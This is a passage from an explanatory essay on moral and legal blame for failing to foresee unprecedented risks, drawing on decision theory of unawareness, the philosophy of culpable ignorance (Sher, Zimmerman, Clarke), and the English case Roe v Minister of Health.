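# Blame for failing to imagine unprecedented risks

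## Not knowing the answer and not knowing the question

Blame for failing to imagine a risk concerns harm that nobody guarded against because the people in charge never thought to ask the question that would have revealed it. Moral philosophers discuss this kind of blame as part of an older debate about when ignorance is an excuse. Courts face it in accident law when a product injures its users in a way its maker never considered, and public inquiries face it after unprecedented disasters.

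Two hypothetical engineers, Ruth and Tom, each design a gas pipeline across a hillside. Ruth knows that hillsides can slide. She reads a ground survey and puts the chance of a slide at one in ten thousand a year, but her estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Tom reads no survey, because it never occurs to him that the ground might move. Both pipes break, and the explosions kill people.

Ruth gave a bad answer to a question, and we can judge her by the survey, her arithmetic, and what other engineers would have made of the same figures. Tom made no estimate, so there is no estimate to criticise. The slide was a known unknown for Ruth, a question posed but not yet answered, and an unknown unknown for Tom, who had not posed the question. Economists call Tom's condition unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind, as opposed to having it in mind and being unsure whether it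 is true. Whether anyone can fairly blame him depends a good deal on what sort of unawareness it was.

### Grades of ignorance

Ignorance comes in degrees, depending on how much of the question a person already grasps. Haas and Vogt (2020), in *Incomplete Ignorance*, distinguish three degrees. A person in complete ignorance about atoms has never heard of them and does not think in terms of them. In unattended incomplete ignorance, she has heard others use the word and gathered that it has to do with what the physical world is made of, but she is not currently thinking about it. In attended incomplete ignorance, something reminds her of this sketchy notion, she notices how sketchy it is, and she starts to wonder what atoms are.

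If Tom trained somewhere flat and had never heard of soil moving downhill, he lacked the knowledge that could have led him to the question. If instead he sat through a lecture on landslides twenty years ago and didn't remember it while working on the design, he already had that knowledge, and a reminder would have been enough. Most people would judge him differently in the two cases.

Haas and Vogt regard asking a question as an accomplishment in itself. To sincerely ask what apex predators are, a person needs a rough concept of them, good enough at least to rule out giraffes. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber makes a related point in *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog. To learn that mercury is toxic, he writes, people must be able to represent the fact in thought or language and have good reason to think the representation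 correct. Hofweber calls ignorance regular when people can ask a question but can never find the answer, such as whether the number of T. rex that ever lived was odd or even. He calls ignorance deep when people cannot represent the fact at all. A squirrel is deeply ignorant of an economic crisis in Greece, and Hofweber expects that humans are deeply ignorant of some facts too.

Facts that no human mind could ever represent are irrelevant to blame. But the same distinction applies to people at a given date. In practice, a designer who needed a concept that nobody had yet formed could no more ask the question than the squirrel could.

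Decision theorists often ignore these differences, with good reason. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count a person as unaware of a possibility if she could not factor it into her decision at the time without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This definition covers both early industrialists who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect and someone who forgets to think about health when choosing a career. A forgotten danger and an inconceivable one have the same effect on a plan, so a theory of planning can treat them alike. A theory of blame cannot, because a little more reflection would have reminded the forgetful person of the danger, and the theory must settle whether she owed anyone that reflection.

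*Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2024), a paper on accident law, distinguishes between being unaware that an act is possible, that a harm is possible, and that a familiar act can cause a harm. Tom may know that hillsides slide and that pipes break, but he has not connected the two.

### Room for "something else"

Standard probability theory cannot describe Tom's situation. Someone who reasons with probabilities starts from a list of everything that might happen and divides 100 per cent among the items. Learning then means removing items or shifting probability between them. A danger missing from the list has no probability at all, which is different from having a probability of zero.

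Some theorists therefore add a catch-all item, "something else". Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, formalize this and illustrate it with two medicines. Each may succeed or fail, which makes four combined outcomes. If each may also have an effect that nobody can yet describe, perhaps a long-term side effect, then each medicine has three possible outcomes and there are nine combinations, of which only four are fully describable. The person choosing can still assign probabilities to the other five. She can also assign a value to the unknown outcome, high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her.

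Suppose somebody asks Tom what will cause his pipeline's first break. He gives corrosion 60 per cent, a faulty weld 30 per cent and something else 10 per cent. Then a geologist mentions moving ground, and Tom has to revise his percentages to include it.

| Cause of the first break | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 60% | 50% |
| Faulty weld | 30% | 25% |
| Moving ground | not on the list | 10% |
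| Something else | 10% | 15% |

Corrosion was twice as likely as a faulty weld, and it still is. Karni and Vierø call this way of revising beliefs reverse Bayesianism, because ordinary Bayesian learning narrows the list and here the list grows. If P stands for the probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ for those after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other and had some probability to begin with:

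P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The rule is conservative. Tom learns nothing about whether rust or bad welding is the worse threat when he hears about moving ground, so he has no reason to change his mind about that. The rule doesn't specify how much probability he should give the new hazard, or what should happen to the probability of "something else", which in Tom's case has grown. Karni and Vierø allow for such an increase. Explorers who filled in the map left fewer regions to discover, but the discovery of atoms, or of the structure of DNA, gave people the sense that they had been more ignorant than they supposed. Tom has just missed one hazard and might reasonably suspect that he has missed others.

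Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ran two laboratory experiments to test whether people reason this way. In one, participants estimated the chances of drawing various prizes from an urn, and the experimenters then added the contents of a second urn to the first. In the other, participants drew marbles from a digital urn without knowing which colours it held. On the whole, people did keep the old odds. The more interesting result for blame is that people seem to need a prompt to allow for something they haven't seen. In the prize experiment, the average participant put the chance of an unseen prize at zero, and the estimate stayed at zero even after the second urn appeared, except among some of those whom the experimenters had forewarned. (The experimenters had told one group that the urn held exactly two prizes, so for that group zero was a sensible first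 answer.) The marble-drawers, who could see that their information was incomplete, were more open to surprises, and about a third still expected a new colour after the last draw.

Reverse Bayesianism faces counterexamples as a general rule of rationality. Steele and Stefánsson point to nineteenth-century physicists, who had opinions about whether the measured speed of light would vary with the observer's motion. When Einstein introduced special relativity, a theory they had never entertained, the relative odds of those opinions rightly shifted. Steele and Stefánsson take a simpler example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and lion a probability of one half each. Then you learn that a few ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads must stay at one half because the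 coin is fair, so lion and Stonehenge now share the other half. Lion falls to, say, 45 per cent, and is no longer as likely as heads.

Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) offers a rival model in which the old odds may change, partly because people can be unsure how to interpret the new idea. Economists still cautiously use the rule that the old odds stay the same. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) restricts it in dealings between two parties, where one side may bring up a new possibility for reasons of its own. After these objections, a modest claim remains, that the old odds hold when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison.

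The catch-all also has critics, and their objection matters more for blame. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, reports an argument made by several philosophers of science that nobody can say how probable "something else" is, because probabilities ought to follow the evidence and nobody can compare the evidence with a hypothesis whose content is unknown. Steele and Stefánsson add that a person can hardly make sense of "all the other ways the world might be", since she would need some grasp of the complete set before she could subtract her own list from it. They accept only a more modest placeholder, for whatever a person suspects she has left out. Their example is solar radiation management, a proposed technique for counteracting climate change. Even its proponents admit that its effects at global scale are beyond present science. A policy-maker might favour it on every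 outcome she can list and still rationally reject it because of what she suspects is missing from the list.

De Canson answers the critics with an example. Someone who has never heard of short stories is given a wrapped book and can think of only two things it might be, a novel or a collection of poems. But the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, so the recipient has good reason to bet that it is something else, even without being able to name a third kind of book. Physicists who remember how many theories their predecessors abandoned have a similar reason to doubt that the true theory is among the current candidates.

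This reply seems right. It shows that evidence can bear on whether a list is complete, though not that the catch-all always deserves a precise number. If an engineer spends one afternoon alone listing the hazards of a kind of structure nobody has built before, she has good reason to think she has missed something, even before she can say what.

### Can a missing question be a fault?

Having a reason to suspect a gap does not by itself make it wrong to ignore it. Many philosophers of knowledge have assumed that the standards of rational thought apply only once someone is considering a hypothesis. Willard-Kyle, who opposes this assumption, calls it the "no bad questions" view in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* (2023) and traces the tradition back at least to Roderick Chisholm. In 1977 Chisholm described a thinker's intellectual duty as trying to accept a proposition if and only if it is true,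 "for every proposition h that he considers", so the duty does not cover propositions he never considers. Richard Feldman wrote in 2000 that the topics one ought to investigate depend on one's interests and on what would improve one's own life or the lives of others, and that these are moral and practical matters.

On this view, Tom may have reasoned flawlessly about corrosion and welds, and he was not irrational to overlook other risks. But Feldman's formulation leaves open whether Tom was morally at fault, and blame for a fatal explosion is mainly moral. An engineer whose pipe runs past houses has a moral reason to investigate what might break it, however epistemologists classify that reason.

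Some go further and argue that rationality can require us to wonder about a question. In *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, Whitcomb and Millson (2023) note that philosophers had published norms that forbid wondering, such as not wondering about what you already know, but almost none that demand it. They imagine Authades, who wonders who wrote the *Republic* and knows that the same person wrote the *Meno*, but refuses to wonder who wrote the *Meno*. They think this is irrational and propose a norm to explain why. Under this norm, it is irrational to wonder about Q1 but not Q2 when, given what one knows, any answer to Q2 would settle Q1. They then tighten the norm so that it doesn't also require Authades to wonder about the 104th digit in the phone book.

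The tightening matters because a looser norm would keep adding questions to wonder about. If people had to wonder about every question whose answer would help even partly, someone who wondered whether it is raining would also have to wonder what all the facts are, and from there whether the number of grains of sand is even. She would have to either wonder about nothing at all or become what Whitcomb and Millson call an "inquiry-pump".

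The norm is of limited use for judging Tom because it applies only to what a person already wonders and knows. If Tom wonders whether his pipe will hold, and knows that it will hold if and only if the hillside does, the norm requires him to wonder whether the hillside will hold. It doesn't require this if he has never connected the two. Whitcomb and Millson also distinguish irrationality from blameworthiness, since an irrational person may have an excuse.

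Evidentialists hold that our only duty as knowers is to fit our beliefs to our evidence. In *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, McWilliams argues that this duty can include a duty to inquire when the evidence is complex. *Ignorance and Inquiry* treats ignorance as a fault, a lack of knowledge that results from some failing of inquiry. If that is correct, then had Tom inquired as well as anyone could ask, he would be unaware but not ignorant.

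### Searching for what one cannot describe

A duty to ask still faces the objection in Plato's *Meno* that nobody can inquire into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire into. *Erotetic Ignorance Does Not Reduce to Factive Ignorance* (Abath 2024) quotes a modern version from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, that a person could direct his efforts at a particular unknown truth only if he already knew it. If we tell Tom to consider whether the hillside will slide, he is aware of the possibility as soon as he understands us. If we tell him to think of whatever he has not thought of, he cannot tell when he has finished.

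Wilholt's own remedy is to aim at questions instead of truths, and the questions can be broad. Tom can ask "What could break this pipe?" using concepts he already has, much as someone with only a rough idea of an apex predator can start from the fact that it is some kind of predator. So a duty to search can specify where to look and whom to ask without describing what there is to find. It could require Tom to walk the route, talk to a geologist, and read the reports on earlier ruptures. Nobody can owe an endless search, as the inquiry-pump shows, but it seems fair to expect a longer one where more lives are at stake.

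Culpability means being open to justified blame, whether for an act, an omission or a state of ignorance. Negligence means creating or ignoring a risk that one was not aware of but should have been, and philosophers disagree about how that "should" can apply to someone who noticed nothing. Outcome responsibility means having to answer for the results of one's acts, for instance by repairing any harm, whether or not one was at fault. In law it takes the form of strict liability, a duty to compensate regardless of fault.

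Ordinary opinion does not distinguish these as sharply as the definitions do. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, 2014) found in four studies of accidents between strangers that a substantial share of people assign liability to someone who was not negligent, though the share varies with the situation. Tom might therefore owe the victims money even if he deserves no blame.

### Four questions

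Whether he deserves blame turns on four questions, which apply to a government or a laboratory as well as to an engineer.

The charge against Tom is much easier to prove if the danger was already in the textbooks. If nobody had thought of it by then, he is being blamed for failing to think of it first, which is a lot to demand of anyone.

Even if someone has already posed a question, a particular person or organisation may not have been able to think of it. Steele and Stefánsson mention Iceland's first hydropower plant, which dates from 1904. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate, but the idea became relatively widely known only in the 1970s, and it played no part in the choice between water and coal. Becker and colleagues call an event unforeseeable when the available information is objectively insufficient for a person to think of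 it, and merely unforeseen when she could have thought of it but did not. Courts have their own test of foreseeability, based on what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen.

Whether they had a duty to search depends more on their role and the stakes than on what they knew. A passer-by on the hillside could have wondered about the pipeline as easily as Tom, but nobody would blame her for not doing so, because Tom was the one who had taken on the job of making it safe.

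It also matters whether a reasonable search would have found the danger in time. A person can neglect a duty to search without thereby causing the harm, if the search would have found nothing or found the danger only after the gas was already flowing. This is harder to judge afterwards, when people know which question mattered. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once one knows that it happened, makes the missed danger look like the first thing to check. Tom's search would have had to pick it out from everything else that might break a pipe.

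## A dog left in a hot car: blame for what one did not notice

Tom may never have learned that hillsides slide, but philosophers who write about unnoticed harm often start with Alessandra, who already knew everything she needed to know. In George Sher's 2009 book *Who Knew?*, she drives to her children's school on a very hot day with the family's border collie, Sheba, in the back of the van. She leaves the dog there because picking up the children has never taken long. This time she has to deal with misbehaviour, unwise punishment and administrative muddle, which takes several angry hours, and she forgets about Sheba. When she and the children get back to the van, the dog is unconscious from the heat.

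Most people would blame Alessandra at least a little, though she bore the dog no ill will and never chose to let it suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether she deserves the blame, and their reasons matter even more for people who would have needed much more than a reminder.

### The search for an earlier wrong

The most sceptical view starts from the ordinary thought that ignorance is an excuse unless it is the person's own fault. Michael Zimmerman built an argument on this thought in 1997, and Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy later published their own versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) breaks the argument into steps, which apply to Alessandra as follows.

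While Alessandra argued with the school staff, she did not know that staying was wrong. She therefore has an excuse, unless she is to blame for having forgotten the dog. Forgetting was not an action, and people cannot believe or remember things at will. So if she is to blame for forgetting, it must be because of something she did or failed to do earlier. In 1983 Holly Smith called such a step a "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant. Perhaps Alessandra should have set an alarm. But she is to blame for not setting one only if she knew at the time that this was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. If she did not know, we have to look for a still earlier benighting act. The regress can stop only at a moment when she saw clearly that she ought to do one thing and did another.

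Alessandra's story contains no such moment, so on this view nobody may blame her for what happened to Sheba.

Tracing means explaining blame for ignorant conduct by an earlier blameworthy act that led to the ignorance. Randolph Clarke's *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense* gives an example in which tracing works. A clinician transfuses blood that does not match her patient's type. She knew the rules required a last look at the chart and the label, which would have shown her the mismatch, but she decided not to bother. She knowingly did wrong by skipping the check, and this led to her later ignorance. Sceptics also require that, when she skipped the check, she was aware that she was risking later ignorance.

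Few careless people meet these conditions. Zimmerman and Levy conclude that people deserve blame much less often than we suppose. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever tell whether someone deserves it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, he thinks this because it is hard to distinguish someone who does wrong while still judging it wrong from someone who has persuaded herself otherwise by the time she acts. Under these conditions, Tom is innocent unless he once consciously judged that he ought to ask about the ground and then did not.

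In *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, Clarke takes this sweeping result as a reason to doubt the principles that lead to it. He says that everyday judgements of blame can go wrong through bias or factual error, but that neither is at work in cases like these. The sceptics trust the theory more than the judgements. Levy and Matthew Talbert have also suggested that the judgements might go wrong because people see the bad result, assume that the person did not care, and blame her for an indifference she never felt. In 2019 Samuel Murray and colleagues published evidence against this explanation. They found that ordinary people held someone responsible for forgetting mainly according to whether she had had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less according to how much she seemed to care. This removes one reason for distrusting the judgements, but it does not show that they are correct.

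Other critics object to requiring a conscious belief. Alessandra believed all afternoon that Sheba was in the van, the way people know their own address while thinking about something else. If dormant beliefs do not count, people can escape blame by deliberately not thinking about what they are doing. Zimmerman replies that a belief she is not thinking of plays no part in her reasons for acting. His critics answer that such beliefs often do play a part. Someone who decides to take a break in the park relies on the belief that the park is pleasant, even if he never thinks about it.

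Dormant knowledge does not cover every case, however. Clarke imagines a father, Bob, who parks at 2:45 in a spot that the school buses need from 3:00, and is then kept inside for half an hour by an administrator's mistake. Bob knows where the car is and knows the rule, and he may even notice the time, but he never concludes that he is blocking the buses. Alessandra may likewise have known all the relevant facts without ever believing that Sheba was in danger. If Tom never learned about landslides, he did not even know the relevant facts.

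### The capacity standard

Many of the sceptics' opponents stop looking for an earlier wrong and adopt a capacity standard, under which we can fairly blame someone for not noticing something if she was able to notice it, had a fair opportunity to, and should have. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended an early version in the 1960s, using the example of a workman who throws slates from a roof into a busy street without checking whether anyone is below. Hart thought the man could say he "couldn't help it" only if he lacked the mental ability to recognise the danger, not merely because he hadn't thought of it.

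Clarke develops the idea through a mistake of his own, real or invented. His wife phones as he leaves the office, and he promises to buy milk at a shop on the way home. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, drives past the shop and arrives without the milk. He did nothing wrong beforehand, since he normally remembers such things and it would be close to a compulsion to set an alarm for each of them. He still thinks his wife could rightly blame him. He therefore proposes conditions that are jointly enough for blame, with no need for tracing. They apply to an omission that is wrong, that the person does not intend and that she is unaware of. She is to blame for it if:

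- she has the ordinary adult capacities to deliberate, decide and act intentionally, and to recognise and respond to moral reasons;
- she is free in failing to do the thing, so that nothing like madness or a stroke accounts for the failure, and she has the ability and the opportunity to do it;
- her unawareness, both that she ought to do the thing and that she is not doing it, falls below a cognitive standard that applies to her, given her own cognitive and volitional abilities and the situation she is in.

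Alessandra is an ordinary adult, and nothing prevented her from walking out to the van. It is less clear whether her forgetting was substandard. Clarke accepts that some situations would excuse it. In *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense* he describes Ann, who is thinking about her work when she drives through a stop sign and kills someone. If Ann had just had a stroke, or if a shrub had grown over the sign, she might not have been capable of noticing it. If a meteorite had exploded in front of her, she might have been capable of noticing it but still have an excuse, because nobody can reasonably expect a driver to watch for signs then. Sher intends the row at the school to be distracting but not overwhelming, and on that assumption Alessandra is to blame.

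Clarke's standard is not a duty to remember, because remembering is not an action and people can have duties only to act. Nor is it an ideal, since ideally Ann would have seen the sign even with a meteorite in front of her. The standard's defenders disagree about what Alessandra is to blame for. Clarke thinks she is to blame for leaving the dog in the van, and that her forgetting may be a fault without being blameworthy. Fernando Rudy-Hiller thinks she is directly to blame for her ignorance. In *Vigilance and Control* (2020), Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas describe the failure as one of vigilance. They argue that although human minds can handle only so much information at a time, we can reasonably demand that people manage it well enough for important things to come to mind when needed.

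All of them have to explain why an unused capacity should reflect badly on anyone. A person who knowingly does wrong shows something about her will, whereas Alessandra merely failed to have a thought. Sher answers that the lapse came from features that make her who she is, such as her devotion to her children and her anxiety about conflict, so in blaming her we respond to the whole person. Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd do not see why it should matter morally that the psychology behind her choices also produced a lapse she did not choose.

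Clarke has a simpler answer, which seems better. He thinks she is blameworthy because she failed to do something she ought to have done and was able to do, not because of the lapse itself. Ignorance would normally excuse that failure, but hers does not because it was substandard. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz added that the careless person herself might accept responsibility, because disowning every lapse would present her as someone who cannot keep track of a dog.

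### Could she have remembered?

None of this works unless Alessandra could have remembered Sheba, and it is hard to establish what someone could have thought of. Sher asks whether she would have remembered in an appropriate range of similar situations. Levy doubts that she would have. She might hardly ever remember the dog in the middle of a long quarrel about her child, and if we count easier situations as similar, the test implies that almost everyone could have noticed almost everything. Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look at her past performance instead. But someone with an excellent memory may have a poor record because she doesn't care, and a good record doesn't show that she still has the ability.

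Alessandra had never before been in a dispute that lasted for hours while a dog waited in the van. The best evidence of what people can notice is what they have noticed in similar situations, and the more unusual the situation, the less of that evidence there is. The same difficulty affects blame for any unprecedented harm.

Some sceptics go further and claim that nobody can be aware of a danger that has not come to mind. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan invite their readers to "try thinking of what you are not thinking of, but should be!" Clarke replies that you can try, by asking yourself whether you are failing to consider something. His answer resembles Wilholt's remedy for the puzzle in the *Meno*. Alessandra could have asked herself what she was forgetting without already having the dog in mind.

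Greenberg (2024), in *Could've known better*, argues that the sceptics' claim owes its appeal to an ambiguity in sentences like "Alessandra couldn't have saved Sheba if she was unaware of the danger." On one reading, she could not both save the dog and remain unaware. That is true, but nobody expects her to do both. On the other reading, her unawareness made her unable to save the dog. Only this second reading would make blame unfair, and it is false if she could have remembered. Greenberg compares her to a man who deliberately takes no precautions. He cannot both take them and deliberately not take them, but this does not show that he was unable to take them. Clarke, in *I Didn't Think of That*, makes a similar point about a light bulb. You cannot change it without a ladder underneath, but you are able to change it if a ladder is leaning against the wall.

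Greenberg's real-life example is Adomako, the anaesthetist in a leading English case on manslaughter by gross negligence. He failed to notice that his patient's oxygen tube had come loose, and the patient died. An expert witness thought a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the signs within 15 seconds. Adomako could not have reconnected the tube without realising that it was loose, but he had the training and several minutes in which to realise it.

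The sceptics may reply that Adomako had only a general ability to notice such things, not the specific ability to notice this one at that moment, just as a tennis player far from any court has only a general ability to play. Greenberg answers that, unlike a missing court, unawareness is not part of a person's circumstances. The sceptics may also say that by the time of the harmful act it was too late to notice anything. Greenberg compares this to the excuse of a friend who decides not to leave home in time for a concert and then points out that he can no longer get there. Or they may object that nobody can notice a danger by choice. But people catch balls by choice, even though they cannot choose each of the small hand movements involved.

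These replies rebut one argument against blame, and Greenberg accepts that there may be others. They also work only if the careless person could have become aware of the danger, which seems clear for Adomako but less clear for Alessandra.

### What she cared about, and what she risked

Talbert and Elizabeth Harman explain blame by quality of will, following P. F. Strawson's idea that we blame people whose conduct shows too little regard for others. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt, even if he has never considered whether slavery is wrong. Harman thinks that a false moral belief can itself be blameworthy when it reveals too little moral concern. But both require the wrongdoer to know the plain facts of what he is doing. Alessandra did not know that she was leaving Sheba to overheat, and she was not indifferent to the dog, so on this account she is not to blame.

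Critics say that Talbert and Harman separate blame from what we could reasonably expect of the wrongdoer. The slaveholder, for example, may have had no way to see that he was doing wrong. Talbert replies that it is not unfair to blame a person who knowingly and deliberately hurt us, even if we could not have expected him to know that it was wrong. This may be right about the slaveholder, but it does not justify blaming someone who was unaware of a danger, since a person who never imagined a harm did not inflict it knowingly.

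Angela Smith extends the account to such people. What a person forgets can reveal what matters to her, as when she forgets a friend's birthday. If Alessandra always remembered her handbag and regularly forgot the dog, we would suspect that she did not care much about the dog. Clarke suggests a compromise for cases in which someone like Alessandra does care. She did not act on her concern that day, although she could have. Resentment may be too strong a response, but anger does not seem out of place.

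Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* (2017), return to tracing but require less of the person at the earlier moment to which blame is traced. Alessandra need not have judged that leaving the dog was wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, she need only have been aware of doing something that carried a risk of forgetting. When she shut the van door, she knew that the day was hot and that Sheba depended on her coming back. If it crossed her mind that school business can drag on and that she might get caught up in it, she knowingly took a risk, and her blame for what happened goes back to that moment, when she could have put the dog on a lead and taken it with her.

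Sher constructed the case to rule out an earlier failure to take care. The delay was unpredictable, and it isn't wrong to leave a dog in a van for a couple of minutes. Nelkin and Rickless answer that such cases usually do involve an earlier failure. They may well be right about hot cars, where the danger is familiar and the precaution is easy. But if it never occurred to Alessandra that she might be delayed, their account gives no grounds for blame, and anyone who still blames her must rely on the capacity standard.

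### A danger nobody has thought of

Now suppose that the day is cool, the windows are open and Alessandra remembers that Sheba is in the van. In sunlight, the van's new seat covers give off a gas that damages dogs' lungs, and Sheba collapses. No chemist, vet or manufacturer has ever considered this possibility.

| Account | Sheba forgotten in the heat | Sheba harmed by the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Regress argument | No blame, unless Alessandra knowingly did wrong earlier | No blame |
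| Capacity standard | Blame, if her forgetting was substandard | No blame |
| Quality of will | No blame, unless her forgetting shows that she cared too little | No blame |
| Tracing to a known risk | Blame, if she was aware that she might forget | No blame, unless she knew that she was taking an unexplored risk |

The capacity theorists, who were readiest to blame Alessandra for forgetting, now agree with the sceptics. In a similar example from Zimmerman, a man called Sam walks past a shop, unaware that he would have won a large prize as its millionth customer. Zimmerman concludes that Sam is blameless because he was unaware of his chance. Clarke thinks he is blameless because he had no evidence of it. Alessandra had no evidence about the gas either. If Sam had read about the prize in the morning paper, then seen the promised signal in the shop window and failed to make the connection, his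 wife would have reason to be annoyed.

The result also fits Greenberg's argument that being unaware does not by itself remove an opportunity, but not being in a position to know does. Suppose a friend invites a tennis player on holiday to a game. If the player's wife told him she had packed his racket and he wasn't listening, he has the opportunity to play. If she secretly hid a new racket in his luggage as a present, and he has no reason to look there, he doesn't have that opportunity.

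In any case, Alessandra was the wrong person to ask about gases, because testing fabrics was the job of Nadia, the chemist who approved the seat covers. Whether Nadia could have thought of the gas depends partly on whether she had the necessary concepts. If the gas harms dogs through a bodily process that no biologist has described, she may have been no more able to ask about it than the squirrel is to ask about Greece.

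The literature on missing concepts deals mostly with moral ones. Rosen's example is a Hittite lord in the second millennium BC who buys and sells people and separates families. According to Rosen, the evidence suggests that until quite late in antiquity nobody thought of objecting to slavery on moral or religious principle, and it would have taken a moral genius to see that it was wrong. Clarke agrees that if this is so, the lord has an excuse, because his failure to recognize the wrong was not substandard.

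In a 2010 paper on the relativism of blame, Miranda Fricker distinguishes routine moral thinking, which uses ideas a society already supplies, from exceptional moral thinking, which goes beyond them. She argues that people deserve blame for failing at the routine kind but not for failing to make an exceptional advance. We can still feel what she calls moral-epistemic disappointment in people who don't make that advance, because someone could in principle have seen further and they did not.

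Michele Moody-Adams is less forgiving. In a 1994 paper on culture and responsibility, she argues that what looks like a limit imposed by culture is often affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. People keep a culture going, and some of them benefit from a practice and would rather not ask whether it is wrong. The Hittite lord could see the families he separated. If it never occurred to him that he was wronging them, this may have been partly because admitting it would have meant giving up his slaves.

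Fricker and Moody-Adams disagree less about blame than about how often an advance is exceptional. Neither blames people for failing to see what they had no means of seeing. Moody-Adams's suspicion applies best where the harm is in plain sight and somebody profits from not looking at it. If Nadia's company had received letters about dogs that collapsed in vans and had filed them under customer relations, its failure to ask about the fabric would look like affected ignorance. Without such letters, finding the gas would be closer to an exceptional discovery. Disappointment hardly seems fair in that case, because many exceptional discoveries depend on luck or instruments, and a chemist who misses one has not fallen short as a chemist.

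### Knowing that the list is incomplete

The strongest argument for blaming Nadia holds even if she could not have thought of the gas. Suppose she spends one afternoon listing ways the seat covers might hurt someone, and comes up with fire, irritating dyes and loose fibres. She knows that the fabric is new and that she worked alone. She also knows that other new materials have caused harms that nobody had listed, so she believes her own list is probably incomplete. She could ask a toxicologist, or leave the covers in a hot van for a month and analyse the air, but she approves them without doing either.

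The gas is still an unknown unknown for her. But "What have I left out?" is a known unknown, because she asked the question and went ahead without answering it. Her position is much like that of the clinician who skipped the last check. If she also believed she ought to search further, even the sceptics' regress can stop at her decision to go ahead. Capacity theorists need only suppose that she could have telephoned a toxicologist. Quality-of-will theorists can say that she showed too little regard for the customers and their animals, and Nelkin and Rickless can point to the moment when she knowingly took a risk.

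Alexander Guerrero's 2007 paper *Don't Know, Don't Kill* defends a related principle of caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a person who eats meat while knowing that he does not know whether the animal had significant moral status. In Guerrero's view he is blameworthy for that alone, even if his ignorance is not his fault and he does not believe he is doing wrong. But the meat-eater knows which question he cannot answer, and he can avoid the risk by eating something else. Nadia cannot avoid unlisted dangers by choosing another fabric, because that fabric may have some too. If she refused to act until her list was complete, she would never approve anything. For her, caution has to mean searching before she approves a fabric, and searching longer when the fabric is stranger or the possible harm is worse.

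One weak point in the argument is that everybody's list of dangers is incomplete, and everybody who thinks about it knows this. Alessandra could have told you that something in the van might harm a dog in a way she had never heard of. Alexander and Ferzan complain that nobody could obey an order to notice everything that bears on risks to others, and their complaint would be fair here if a vague sense of one's own fallibility were enough for blame. So blame requires some evidence that this particular list is poor, such as the novelty of the fabric or the single afternoon Nadia spent on the list, and it has to be her job to improve it.

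A more serious difficulty is that people often don't suspect that their lists are incomplete, as the prize experiment by Becker and colleagues showed. An overconfident Nadia would have approved the covers without any doubt, and it would be perverse if her confidence protected her from blame. William FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is culpable when it results from vices such as overconfidence or incuriosity and the person could reasonably have done better. Levy objects that someone who doesn't recognise her overconfidence has no reason, from her own point of view, to correct it. A capacity theorist can reply that asking "What have I missed?" takes no special knowledge, and that a professional who never asks it falls below the standard for her work. That reply seems right, but it gives up the argument's main attraction, which was that it might persuade people who reject the capacity standard.

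Even if Nadia knew about the gap, she might honestly think that one afternoon was enough. She would then be aware of a risk but not of doing wrong. Guerrero, Nelkin and Rickless would still allow blame, but Zimmerman would not. Zimmerman also requires her to have had in mind the kind of harm that occurred, while Nelkin and Rickless accept a more general belief that someone might be harmed. Courts have had to choose between similar positions.

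Finally, the search has to be one that would have found the danger. A measurement can reveal a danger that nobody has thought of, so Nadia might well find the gas by analysing the air in a hot van for a month. If she would have found it, her failure to search is the reason Sheba collapsed, and she is to blame for the collapse. But if the gas escapes only after the fabric has aged for ten years, or no existing instrument can detect it, the month in the van would have shown nothing. She would then be to blame for not searching, much as a driver is to blame for not looking at a junction that happens to be empty, but not for Sheba's collapse. Whether she or her company should pay the vet is a separate matter of outcome responsibility.

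## Two contaminated hospital supplies: legal liability for unknown dangers

English courts have faced both questions that Nadia's case leaves open: whether a person in her position is at fault and, even if not, whether somebody should pay. Two men who had lost the use of their legs after spinal injections sued a hospital for negligence and lost in 1954. Patients who had caught hepatitis C from donated blood won in 2001 under a newer law that did not require them to prove negligence.

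### The ampoules at Chesterfield

On 13 October 1947 Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley each had a minor operation at the hospital in Chesterfield, Derbyshire. The anaesthetist, Malcolm Graham, injected both with nupercaine, a spinal anaesthetic that came in sealed glass ampoules. Both men were paralysed from the waist down, and were still paralysed when their case reached the appeal judges seven years later.

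The trial judge traced the injuries to a precaution against infection. The outside of an ampoule was not sterile, so a needle that touched it could carry an infection into the spine. Graham's senior colleague, Dr Pooler, therefore began storing the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant also called carbolic acid, and after some thought Graham did the same. The judge found that phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see, and that Graham had then injected it with the anaesthetic.

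Graham missed a risk closely related to one he was guarding against. He knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous and that it could get into an ampoule through a crack, so he examined every ampoule before he used it. But he "never conceived the idea of a crack that he could not see", as Lord Justice Morris said in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954).

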